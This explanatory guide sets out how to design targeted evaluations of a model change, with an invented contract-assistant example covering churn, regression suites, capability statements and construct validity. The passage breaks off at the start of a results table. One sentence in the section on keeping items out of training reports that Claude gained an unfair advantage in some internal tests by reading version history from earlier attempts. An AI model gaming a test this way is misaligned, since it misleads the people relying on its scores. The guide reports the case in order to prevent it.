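# Designing evaluations for the specific capability that a model change affects

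## What is a targeted evaluation of a model change, and why can an overall score miss the change?

A targeted evaluation of a model change tests the specific capability that developers meant to improve. They choose questions that require that capability, run the old and new versions of the AI system on them, and compare the results. A "model change" is any alteration that can affect the system's outputs, from retraining the model to rewording its instructions. Developers more often rerun some general benchmarks and check whether an overall score went up. That takes little effort, but an overall score can stay the same even though the capability they worked on got much better, or rise even though something customers rely on broke.

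Many developers have no test that would show the difference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its announcement of a July 2026 session, *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), that most teams shipping AI agents (models that call tools and take several steps on their own) cannot tell whether a new model improves their product. Anthropic gave no figures and was advertising a session on this problem, so "most" is an impression from working with customers.

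Suppose a small company sells an assistant that answers questions about commercial contracts, and its customers keep reporting one kind of mistake. In one lease, clause 8 lets the tenant leave early on ninety days' notice, but clause 41, sixty pages later, suspends that right while any rent is overdue. A user asks whether a tenant who owes a month's rent can give notice now, and the assistant finds clause 8 and answers yes. The team fine-tunes the model to improve its ability to combine distant clauses. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, specialised set of examples, in this case contracts in which the answer depends on two clauses far apart. The team now wants to know whether the fine-tuning worked.

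### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation gives a system inputs and scores its outputs, which are called responses. The smallest unit of an evaluation is an item. In the invented example, an item is one lease, one question about it and the criteria for a correct answer. Responses vary from run to run, so evaluators often collect several for each item. A grader then scores each response. The grader may be code that checks for an exact answer, a second language model that applies written criteria, or a person. A metric turns the grades into a number, such as accuracy, which is the share of items with a correct response.

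A benchmark is a fixed set of items, with grading rules, that different people can run on different models. An aggregate score combines results from many items or benchmarks, for example by averaging them. A score means little without a baseline, and the natural baseline for a model change is the old version's score on the same items. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, uses "evaluation" for a single set of test items, which others call a benchmark.

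The score also depends on two kinds of software, both called harnesses. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates the evaluation harness, which runs the items and grades the results, from the agent harness, which gives the model prompts and tools and carries out its actions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% when Anthropic first ran it on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce some of the tasks exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive agent harness, the same model scored 95%.

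Two careful teams can run the same tasks and still get scores that shouldn't be compared. The data company Surge AI publishes GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 tasks on long professional documents, and sends each model the raw PDF. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks but sends extracted text and page images, and uses a different model as judge. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. A team that changes its model and its harness in the same week has the same problem comparing its own results from before and after.

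### Kinds of model change

Developers can alter a system in at least seven places:

- New weights: the team replaces one model with its successor, such as Qwen2.5 with Qwen3.
- Training data: the team adds several thousand annotated leases to the fine-tuning set.
- Reward signal: during reinforcement learning, the team starts to penalise answers that cite no clause.
- System prompt: the team adds a standing instruction to check the definitions section before answering.
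- Tools: the assistant gains a function that searches the contract for a phrase.
- Inference settings: the team lowers the reasoning effort, the amount of working-out the model does before it answers, to save money.
- Surrounding software: the product starts to cut long contracts into pieces and passes only some of them to the model.

New data and new rewards both reach users as new weights, but listing them separately is useful because a team can reverse one and keep the other. The last four items do not change the weights, and developers may be tempted to treat them as too minor to test. Some changes happen without the team's knowledge. NAAIMES warns that a provider may serve a degraded model, for example one whose weights are stored at lower precision, and that the effect on behaviour can be hard to detect from aggregate results.

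### Three questions behind one number

Suppose the invented team reruns its usual benchmarks and the overall score rises from 71 to 72. Readers tend to draw three conclusions from this, each of which could be true without the others: the new version is better overall, the fine-tuning did what the team wanted, and it damaged nothing. The assistant might have learned to combine distant clauses without visibly affecting the overall score. Or the score might have risen because the grader parses the new version's answer format more reliably, even though the assistant still misses clause 41. In either case, the assistant might also have begun to report exceptions in contracts that contain none.

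Damage is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a rising average looks like evidence against it. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) counts the items that go from wrong to right after a change, R, separately from those that go from right to wrong, G. The change in accuracy depends only on the net change, N = R − G. The churn, C = R + G, counts every item whose result changed. A revision that fixes two items and breaks none has the same N as one that fixes ten and breaks eight.

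Mitra and Mahmud compared models' results before and after a program automatically rewrote the prompts. On 49 legal questions about hearsay, the rewritten prompt corrected seven of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers but made six others wrong, a net gain of one. On 393 general-knowledge questions from the benchmark MMLU, a rewritten prompt corrected 31 of GPT-4o-mini's answers and made 23 others wrong, a net gain of eight. Some results also changed when they reran an unchanged prompt, so these counts mix the effects of rewriting with ordinary variation in the models' outputs.

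New weights produce the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared Qwen2.5, with seven billion parameters, and Qwen3, with eight billion, on 3,000 questions from the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but the new model got 365 of the old model's 1,245 correct answers wrong, which implies that roughly 430 other answers went from wrong to right. Random sampling does not explain the losses, because Sheng and Lu took each model's single most probable answer. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, though, because the models chose an option without working through the problem and the losses clustered where the old model had been least confident. The losses also varied greatly between tests. On a set of school mathematics problems, where the models wrote out their reasoning, the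 same update broke only 31 of 1,196 correct answers.

Bigger and newer models have steadier average scores, but Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found in *The Illusion of Robustness* that their accuracy on individual questions can still change substantially. They placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each benchmark question, collected twenty answers per question with the padding and twenty without, and subtracted an estimate of the change that chance alone would produce. GPT-5.5's accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its average rose by 0.6 points, while the worst-affected tenth of the questions lost about 12 points. The padding is artificial, but products similarly add text to the input when new software starts passing extra documents to a model.

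### The arithmetic of averaging

Churn concerns items within one benchmark. Averaging across benchmarks hides changes in a second way, and here the arithmetic is simple. If an aggregate score is the plain average of 20 benchmarks, then its change is the sum of the 20 individual changes divided by 20. A gain of 6 points on one benchmark, with the rest unchanged, raises the average by 6/20 = 0.3 points. A loss of 6 points on another brings the total back to exactly zero. (In practice, scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together from one model to the next, but a narrow fine-tune gives no guarantee of that.)

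When an index weights its benchmarks unequally, each benchmark's change counts in proportion to its weight. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations. The one closest to the invented team's problem is GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long documents and carries 5% of the total weight. A 6-point gain on GDP.pdf raises the index by 0.3 points, the same as in the 20-benchmark case.

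The benchmark score also dilutes the gain before it reaches the index. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 100 GDP.pdf tasks depend on combining distant passages. A model that improves by 30 points on those tasks, a huge gain for the contract team, improves by 6 points on GDP.pdf and by 0.3 on the index. Even these figures are optimistic, because the headline metric for GDP.pdf counts an attempt as a success only if it meets every criterion for the task, and the 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, nearly 13 each. If the model now combines clauses 8 and 41 but still gets a date wrong, its answer scores zero, as it did before. Artificial Analysis also reports the average share of criteria met, which would show such a gain, but the index uses the stricter metric.

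### What aggregate scores are good for

Aggregate scores are still useful. A company that wants one model for a few hundred employees and can't predict their requests has good reason to prefer a broad average to any narrow test. Artificial Analysis describes its index as a way to compare language models in general, and adds that it may not apply directly to every use. The hypothetical contract team might reasonably consult it when choosing which model to fine-tune.

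Overall scores are also useful for tracking long trends, which a narrow test, such as one of contract clauses, can't show. Single benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale by estimating from all the results together how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. This makes it possible to compare models released years apart, even if the older one's tests are now too easy for the newer one. Using the index, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the lead for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

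The same design makes the index a poor way to judge a narrow change. Epoch AI intends it to capture broad capability "rather than performance on specific skills", and notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain. A fine-tuned contract assistant could therefore score low even if it handles contracts very well.

### Capability tests and regression tests

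Anthropic's guide recommends two kinds of test for judging a particular change. A capability test covers tasks that the system still struggles with, so its pass rate should start low and leave room to improve. A regression test covers tasks that the system already handles, so its pass rate should stay near 100%. "Regression" here is the software industry's term for a decline in performance after an update, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), and is unrelated to the statistical method.

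The two kinds of question need separate scores because the same change in score means different things for each. Suppose the invented team has 100 distant-clause questions and 400 routine ones, such as finding the rent or the expiry date. Before the fine-tuning, the assistant gets 30 of the distant-clause questions and 396 of the routine ones right. Afterwards, it gets 40 and 386 right. The combined score is 426 out of 500 both times, or 85.2%. Separate scores show a real but modest improvement on the hard questions, from 30% to 40%, and a drop from 99% to 96.5% on questions that customers could reasonably expect the assistant to get right. Many teams would hold back the release because of that drop.

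Once the assistant reliably passes the distant-clause questions, they can no longer show improvement. The team can then move them to its regression suite, the set of tests it reruns after every change, but it needs harder questions to measure further progress. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a company that makes code-review software. Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests used short, single-step coding tasks, while the model had improved on longer and more complex work.

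In one of its courses, Anthropic advises teams to add a permanent test to their regression suite for each production incident. It also advises them to rerun the suite whenever someone changes the model, the agent's instruction file, or the scripts around the agent.

Some benchmarks check within each task both that the model achieves the goal and that it doesn't break what already worked. In SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from software projects, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking tests that already passed. For its version of AutomationBench, a set of office-automation tasks, Artificial Analysis sorts the checks into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which hold at the start and must still hold at the end. Breaking one guardrail reduces the task's score to zero, however many objectives the agent has met. Where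 damage is serious, this rule is better than averaging the checks, because meeting more objectives can't make up for the damage. However, it catches only the damage that someone thought to check for, and an average across tasks can still hide a new failure on one task if the model newly succeeds on another.

Descript, which makes video-editing software, tests whether its editing agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked, and does it well. According to Anthropic, Descript runs separate suites for quality and regressions. The hypothetical contract team could do the same, but it would first have to decide what belongs in the capability suite, including whether two clauses on facing pages count as distant and whether a definition that changes a clause's meaning counts as a second clause.

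## How do you define the capability that a change is meant to affect?

A capability statement is a written definition of the intended capability, the one that the change should improve. It covers the inputs, the conditions, what counts as success and what the team leaves out. For example, the invented contract team can't find out by running the model whether clauses on facing pages count as distant, so it has to decide and record the decision in the statement.

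Without such a definition, disagreements about meaning surface later as disagreements about the test. Suppose an engineer reports that accuracy rose from 30% to 40%, and a lawyer objects that half the questions were too easy. The lawyer may define "distant" differently from the engineer, or may share the engineer's definition and think the questions were badly written. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates these disputes with a four-level scheme borrowed from the social sciences: a loose background concept, with all the meanings people attach to it; an explicit definition; the instruments, such as test questions and grading rules; and the resulting measurements.

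In Wallach and colleagues' main example, a team measures how much demeaning text a system produces, and defines such text by a list of linguistic patterns. A colleague notices that the list leaves out common slurs. Better annotators can't fix that, because they would apply the same incomplete list. Wallach and colleagues add that people who don't build evaluations can still debate a definition if it exists separately from the test. For the contract team, those people are lawyers and customers.

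### From the change to a written definition

The contract team can work out its definition in six steps:

1. State what changed. The team fine-tuned the model on 3,000 questions about leases, each with an answer that quotes two clauses. It left the system prompt, the tools and the inference settings alone.
2. State how the change should alter the outputs. The old version tended to stop at the first relevant clause. Training on answers that quote two clauses should teach the model to look for another.
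3. Name the capability as something the assistant does with an input. "Gives the answer that follows from two distant clauses" points to a test. "Better legal reasoning" could mean almost anything.
4. Fix the conditions and exclusions: which contracts, which settings, and which hard cases the team won't count.
5. Split the capability into parts. For the tenant who owes a month's rent, the assistant has to find clause 8, find clause 41, see that clause 41 overrides clause 8, and apply both to the facts.
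6. Predict which scores should rise and which should stay still, before anyone runs the test.

It is tempting to skip the mechanism in step 2, but the predictions depend on it. The same training data could teach the model at least three different things:

| What the model may have learned | Questions on two distant clauses | Questions on two clauses on one page | Questions on contracts with no exception |
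|---|---|---|---|
| To keep searching after the first relevant clause | Rise | Little change | Little change |
| How one clause overrides another | Rise | Rise | Little change |
| That an exception usually decides the answer | Rise | Rise | Fall |

All three would raise the score on the targeted test, the set of items the team builds to measure the stated capability. If the team ran only this test, it would see a success even if the assistant had merely learned to suspect an exception everywhere. The questions in the last column are control items, which resemble the targeted test's items but can be answered without the intended capability.

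Predictions like these concern groups of items. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over "capability slices", groups of items that share similar conditions. A single failure might come from ambiguous wording, an unlucky run or a grading error, so the contract team should look at, say, all the questions whose second clause is a definition before deciding that the assistant can't handle definitions.

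The full capability statement for the invented assistant might look like this:

- Change: fine-tuning on 3,000 questions about leases, with everything else as before.
- Capability: given a whole contract and a question that depends on two distant clauses, the assistant gives the answer that follows from both.
- Inputs: leases, supply agreements and service agreements in English, 30 to 150 pages long, each with one question in a customer's words. The question names no clause and doesn't hint that there is more than one.
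- Distant: at least ten pages lie between the clauses, so facing pages don't count.
- Clause: any provision that changes the answer. A definition counts if the answer would be different without it.
- Conditions: the product's current prompt, tools and reasoning effort, with the full text of the contract in the model's input.
- Success: the answer is right for the facts in the question and identifies both clauses. Wording, length and layout don't matter.
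- Exclusions: questions that need a third clause, a statute or a court decision; clauses on whose meaning two lawyers disagree; scanned pages. Recalling a contract from the training data doesn't count as combining its clauses.
- Parts: finding the first clause, finding the second, recognising how they interact, and applying them to the facts.
- Should rise: accuracy on distant-clause questions, mainly because the assistant finds the second clause more often.
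- Should stay still: accuracy on questions that one clause settles, on pairs of clauses on one page, and on contracts with no exception.

The ten-page limit is arbitrary, but stating it lets two people sort the same questions the same way. The team can report results for gaps of ten to thirty pages separately from those for longer gaps to see whether the choice of limit matters.

### From the definition to a score

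A definition still has to lead to a score that someone can act on. For this purpose, *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from educational testing into Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, which treats a benchmark like a school exam. Examiners can't observe reading comprehension directly, so they collect answers as evidence of it.

Designers first state the evaluation's intended use, including which systems they will test, who will use the results, and for what purpose. The contract team will compare two versions of its own assistant to decide whether to release the new one. If it were choosing between several companies' models, it would need a different test, perhaps with a prompt suited to each model. Liu and colleagues warn that designers who don't state a use tend to choose whatever is convenient or customary.

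The designers then work through five modules. In each, they describe their choice, justify it and support it. A justification is only a hypothesis about why the choice will work, and support is the evidence for that hypothesis. The invented team's answers might be:

| Module | Describe | Justify | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the test measures | The capability statement | Customers complain about this mistake | A lawyer sorts 200 complaints by cause |
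| Content: the pool of possible items | Contracts in which two distant clauses settle a question | Neither clause gives the answer alone | Lawyers try the questions with one clause hidden |
| Adaptation: how the team instructs or prepares the model | The product's own prompt, for both versions | Customers use that prompt | Two other wordings give a similar result |
| Assembly: which items go into the test | Equal numbers of exceptions, conditions and definitions | Complaints involve all of them | A second selection from the pool gives a similar result |
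| Evidence: how responses become a score | One point for a right answer that identifies both clauses, then an average | A bare yes or no could be a guess | Lawyers regrade a sample |

The capability module comes first because it connects the test to its use. It takes up three of the 20 questions on Liu and colleagues' worksheet. To describe the capability, designers define it, say in what context the definition holds, and consider how it differs from other people's definitions and from neighbouring capabilities. To justify it, they connect it to the intended use and ask whether the systems could have the capability at all. The contract team might fail here if its software passed only pieces of each contract to the model, because the model might then never receive clause 41, however it was trained. To support the definition, designers cite theory or studies of what users need.

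Liu and colleagues tried the framework on three published benchmarks: BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions asked by real users; SuperGLUE, which combines eight datasets to measure general language understanding; and HELM, a broad benchmark that began with 15 datasets. For each benchmark, two or three of them filled in the worksheet using the paper that introduced it. They found little in any of the papers about who should use the results or how.

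The definitions also had gaps. SuperGLUE described one dataset as a causal reasoning task but neither defined causal reasoning nor explained how it contributes to general language understanding. HELM connected its overall aim of practical utility to seven narrower qualities. However, it described one of these, accuracy, as an umbrella term for accuracy-like metrics, which defines the quality by how it is measured. It also reused BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things, without explaining why questions collected for another purpose would reveal it. The three papers often justified a metric only by citing earlier work, and they rarely gathered evidence that their choices suited the capability.

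Some of the missing reasons may be on the benchmarks' websites or in their code, which Liu and colleagues didn't consult. They also didn't test whether teams that follow the framework build better benchmarks. They acknowledge that using it takes time and could become a box-ticking exercise.

### How well published benchmarks define what they measure

Three benchmarks are a small sample, but *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445. The review started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini narrowed those to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each paper.

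They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what the benchmark measured. They judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. They also found that 61.2% of the benchmarks treated what they measured as a composite of several abilities, and 36.5% treated it as a single whole.

These percentages depend on reviewers' judgements, which sometimes differed. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers. A company's private tests of its own product may define capabilities better, because the company knows how the product is used, or worse, because no outsider reads the definitions.

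Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to define the capability precisely, state the definition's scope, acknowledge what it leaves out, and measure any sub-components separately. When people disagree about what a term means, it helps to state what it excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. The contract team's statement does this in its last exclusion.

Bean and colleagues illustrate the advice with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its creators offered it as a way to probe informal reasoning and attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but find the inference from "math problems" to "logical reasoning" unclear. They suggest labelling each problem by how much of each skill it demands. The contract team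 would make a similarly unclear inference if it announced better legal reasoning after a gain on distant clauses.

### Having a capability and showing a behaviour

The contract team's statement covers only the product's current prompt. A model that fails with that prompt might succeed with another, so a score can change either because the model can do something new or because it responds differently to a particular prompt. This difference was central to a 2023 dispute about ChatGPT.

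In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. At first they tested mathematics by asking the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and Scientific American reported these figures in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. On 50 easy programming problems, an automatic judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

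In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The programs had failed because the June version put extra text around its code, and the study had not checked whether the code was correct without that text.

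Chen and colleagues then revised their study. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 primes and 500 composites fell from 84.0% in the earlier version to 51.1% in the June version, which called 98.7% of the numbers composite. After they removed the extra text from the programs, the share that passed was 52% for the earlier version and 70% for the June version. GPT-4 had become better at writing correct code but worse at following the instruction to return only code.

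Even the 84.0% depends on which composites the test includes. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of these are even or end in 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and every other number prime would therefore also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with factors below 30 to rule out such shortcuts. We can't tell from the score whether the March version used this shortcut or a real test for primes. A written rule excluding numbers with obvious factors would have avoided the problem.

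Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability. The extra text can break software that runs the model's output directly, even when the code inside that text is correct. The contract team can therefore leave layout out of its capability statement only if its regression suite checks the layout that its software expects.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a more exact account, in which a model can do something if it reliably succeeds when it "tries" under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt. "Tries" here implies no intention. A model tries to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. An evaluator can check this by changing the input in ways that matter to the task, which should change the output, and in ways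 that don't, which should leave it the same. A model told to answer 57 to everything gets 23 + 34 right, but it also answers 57 to 24 + 34, so it isn't adding.

The contract team can do the same. It can rewrite clause 41 so that only three months' unpaid rent suspends the right to leave. The tenant who owes one month can then give notice, so the assistant's answer should change from no to yes. If the team only rewords the question, the answer should stay the same. An assistant that answers as if there were always an exception would probably say no each time. Harding and Sharadin concede that such tests can't rule out every other explanation, and that it is sometimes unclear whether a change matters to the task.

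Their account also suggests that fine-tuning may change how often a model tries to do something without changing whether it can. For instance, training on human preferences makes a model much less likely to produce hate speech, but the right prompt can still elicit it. If a small amount of fine-tuning makes a model succeed, Harding and Sharadin take that as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. The contract team could test this with little effort by prompting the old version to look for other clauses that limit the first. If the old version then does as well as the new one, it already had the ability, and an extra sentence in the prompt might have replaced the fine-tuning.

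To decide whether to release the change, though, the team needs to know what the assistant will do for customers. Harding and Sharadin allow for such "deployment-specific" abilities, which evaluators assess by holding fixed whatever the product holds fixed. The team also has to decide how often the assistant must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as a stable capability only if the model's probability of success reaches a set threshold, which rules out lucky guesses. The team can compare two versions without a threshold, but it needs one before it tells customers that the assistant can combine distant clauses.

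### Rival accounts of construct validity

In psychology, a construct is something that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct, and psychologists have disagreed for decades about how to establish it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of construct validity, with broad capabilities such as reasoning in mind. Each account would require different work from a team testing a single change.

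On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, the capability must exist in the model, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. The contract team would have to find the internal components that connect one clause with another, show that the fine-tuning altered them, and show that disabling them brings back the old mistakes. Freiesleben considers this demand too strong for reasoning, because researchers have mostly traced only narrow behaviours, such as addition, to parts of a model. Combining two clauses is narrower than reasoning, so the search is more likely to succeed, but a small company is unlikely to attempt it.

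The inferential account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, concerns the conclusions people draw from a score. The contract team would write down every step between the score and the release: that the gain isn't a grading error, that it would appear on other questions that fit the statement, that it would appear on customers' own contracts, and that it would prevent enough mistakes to justify the release. Each step needs its own evidence. Freiesleben objects that the account spreads validity over so many inferences that it's hard to say where validity is established, and that it gives little help in working out what the construct is.

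Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. A nomological network is a web of expected relations between capabilities and tests, and each capability is defined by its place in it. Researchers draw up the network, build tests for narrow tasks, check whether scores correlate across models as expected, and resolve any conflicts. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from a theory of human cognitive abilities in which reasoning is linked to working memory.

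The contract team has no such theory of clauses, but it could predict that scores on distant clauses rise and fall with scores on other long documents and have little to do with politeness. Testing that prediction would require many models, because with only two versions of one assistant, any two scores that change are perfectly correlated. Results from many models can also yield statistical estimates of capabilities, as in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), but even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show what this fine-tuning did. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that several indicators may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement is useful evidence only if there is also an account of why they measure the intended property.

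When results contradict the network, either the test or the theory may be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first. A team that tests a change may also be wrong about how the change works. If performance improves as much on questions about two clauses on one page as on questions about distant clauses, the test may be sound, and the model may have learned how clauses override each other instead of how to search.

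The inferential account seems the most practical for one narrow change. The objection that it leaves the construct vague matters less once the team has a capability statement, and the release depends on the steps this account requires. The nomological account is still useful for its practice of predicting both which scores should change and which shouldn't.

### How narrow the definition should be

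Narrowly defined capabilities are easier to test faithfully. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) cites an argument that benchmarks can faithfully represent only well-specified tasks, a standard that general language benchmarks such as SuperGLUE arguably fail. A test of "legal reasoning" would also fail this standard.

A team can also define the capability too narrowly. Suppose the contract team defined it as recognising that a clause on unpaid rent suspends a tenant's right to leave early. Almost every question it wrote would be the same one with new names and dates. A high score would show that the assistant can answer those questions, but not that it can handle a supplier's liability cap and the exception forty pages later. This is construct underrepresentation, in which a test misses part of what it should measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled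 Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials of people working with AI, warns against outcome measures that cover only the part of the work that the AI makes easier. Developers who fine-tune a model are similarly tempted to define the capability by their training data, where a gain is most likely.

The contract team trained only on leases, but its customers also upload supply and service agreements, so its definition covers all three. The team should report separate scores for each type. If only the lease score rises, it can claim an improvement only for leases. A company whose customers all used one standard lease could reasonably choose a much narrower definition.

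An older experiment gives some evidence that tests of specific capabilities can predict performance beyond their own items. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) describes 100 versions of BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative. The versions had similar accuracy on the kind of review they were trained on, but their scores on tests of eight capabilities helped to predict their performance on other kinds. However, versions that did better on some capabilities did worse on these other kinds, so a definition that seems sensible can still identify a capability that doesn't help users.

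Before building the test, the contract team can check its definition by asking a lawyer who has seen none of the team's questions to write ten that fit it. If all ten are variations on one lease dispute, the definition is probably too narrow. If the team wants to reject half of them as irrelevant, it has left something out of the definition.

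## How do you construct tests for one capability?

A good test item separates systems that have the capability from systems that lack it. A system that has the capability can fail an item because the question is ambiguous or the grader is faulty, and a system that lacks it can pass because the question contains a giveaway. The contract team can use the capability statement to decide which questions belong in its test, but it still has to write them in a way that prevents both errors.

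### Where items come from

Most teams can start with real failures. Anthropic recommends beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks from the bug tracker and the support queue, because early changes to a product tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small test. The contract team can use its complaints, such as the one about the tenant who owes a month's rent. A lawyer can remove the customer's details and write down the right answer.

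But complaints are a biased sample because they contain only questions that the old version got wrong, some of them by bad luck. The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, describes the same problem in public benchmarks whose creators keep only the questions that a leading model fails. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right and the creators keep the other 30%. That model now scores zero, while an equally good model whose errors were independent of the first one's would score 70%. Real models share many of their errors, so the effect is smaller, but any randomness makes the next model look better than it is. The contract team can use each complaint as a pattern for new questions instead of copying it, then run the old version on the finished test to get its baseline.

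Experts can write test items for problems that customers haven't reported yet. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a labor-intensive example, a coding benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task. A question about a lease takes far less time to write, but the contract team still needs a lawyer to write questions about supply agreements, since nearly all its complaints concern leases.

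Generating items automatically takes the least work. A program can take a real lease, insert an exception and move it to any page, and a language model can write the question. A lawyer should then check the result by answering a sample of the questions without seeing the expected answers, and by looking for signs of the editing, such as an inserted clause in a more modern style than the clauses around it.

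Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% included handwritten items, 42.6% reused items from other benchmarks and 31.2% included items generated by language models. About one in eight used only data that was easy to get. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with larger numbers. Published lease templates would give the contract team a similar problem, because they tend to be tidier than the contracts that customers upload.

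### Writing and checking an item

Anthropic considers a test item good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a response. Everything the grader checks should also be clear from the question. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found that some tasks required a script but didn't specify where to save it, even though the grader checked only one location. If the contract team's grader requires clause numbers, the prompt has to ask for them.

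Each item also needs a reference solution, a response that passes the grader. Writing one shows that the item can be solved and that the grader accepts the solution. When a leading model fails an item on all 100 attempts, Anthropic first suspects a flaw in the item rather than a lack of ability in the model.

Test items of graded difficulty can show which part of a capability a model lacks. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, uses the same questions at three levels but gives the agent less information at each harder level (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Life After Benchmark Saturation*). The benchmark's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, describes the easiest level as interpreting results and the hardest as reproducing the paper in full.

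The contract team could do the same with its distant-clause questions. At the easy level, the assistant sees only clauses 8 and 41. At the middle level, it sees the whole lease and a note that both clauses matter. At the hard level, it sees the whole lease without the note, as it would in the product. If the old version passes the easy level and fails the hard one, it can combine the clauses but doesn't find them. The fine-tuning should then help most at the hard level.

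### Keeping items out of training

A model may pass an item because it saw the answer in training. For the contract team, the most likely source of those answers is its own fine-tuning data. The team should split its material by contract rather than by question, so that no lease supplies both training and test questions. Many landlords use the same standard form, so the team should treat all leases on the same form as one contract.

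Public tests also leak when people copy their questions into papers and forum posts. Bean and colleagues recommend including a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to keep the test out of their training data. Wei's *Successful language model evals* passes on a suggestion from the linguist Chris Manning to keep one public test and one private test, and watch for models whose scores on the two differ a lot. CORE-Bench held back a second set of papers for use once an agent scored above 80% on the first.

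This works inside a company too. The contract team's engineers could use 200 questions while they adjust the training data, and run another 100 only before a release. If the score rises on the 200 but not on the 100, they have probably fitted the model to those 200 questions.

Agents can also find answers during a test. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Each attempt should start from a clean copy of the environment.

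### Control items

Control items, which don't require the intended capability, help show whether scores on the distant-clause questions rose for another reason. For example, the new version might be better at processing long documents, or at interpreting exceptions wherever they appear.

The contract team can write items in four groups by combining long or short contracts with answers that depend on one clause or two. In all four groups, the same invented tenant asks, "I'm a month behind on the rent. Can I give notice now?", and the right answer is no.

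| | One clause needed | Two clauses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short contract, 4 pages | Clause 3 lets the tenant leave on ninety days' notice unless any rent is overdue | Clause 3 lets the tenant leave on ninety days' notice; clause 5, on the next page, suspends that right while any rent is overdue |
| Long contract, 90 pages | Clause 8 lets the tenant leave on ninety days' notice unless any rent is overdue | Clause 8 lets the tenant leave on ninety days' notice; clause 41, sixty pages later, suspends that right while any rent is overdue |

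Only the long contract with two relevant clauses tests the intended capability. The long contract with one relevant clause tests whether the assistant can find a provision in a long document, and the short contract with two tests whether it understands that one clause can override another. The short contract with one relevant clause requires neither skill, so a low score there suggests a problem with the vocabulary, the prompt or the grader.

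Suppose the old version scores as follows, and the new version improves mainly on the targeted group:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
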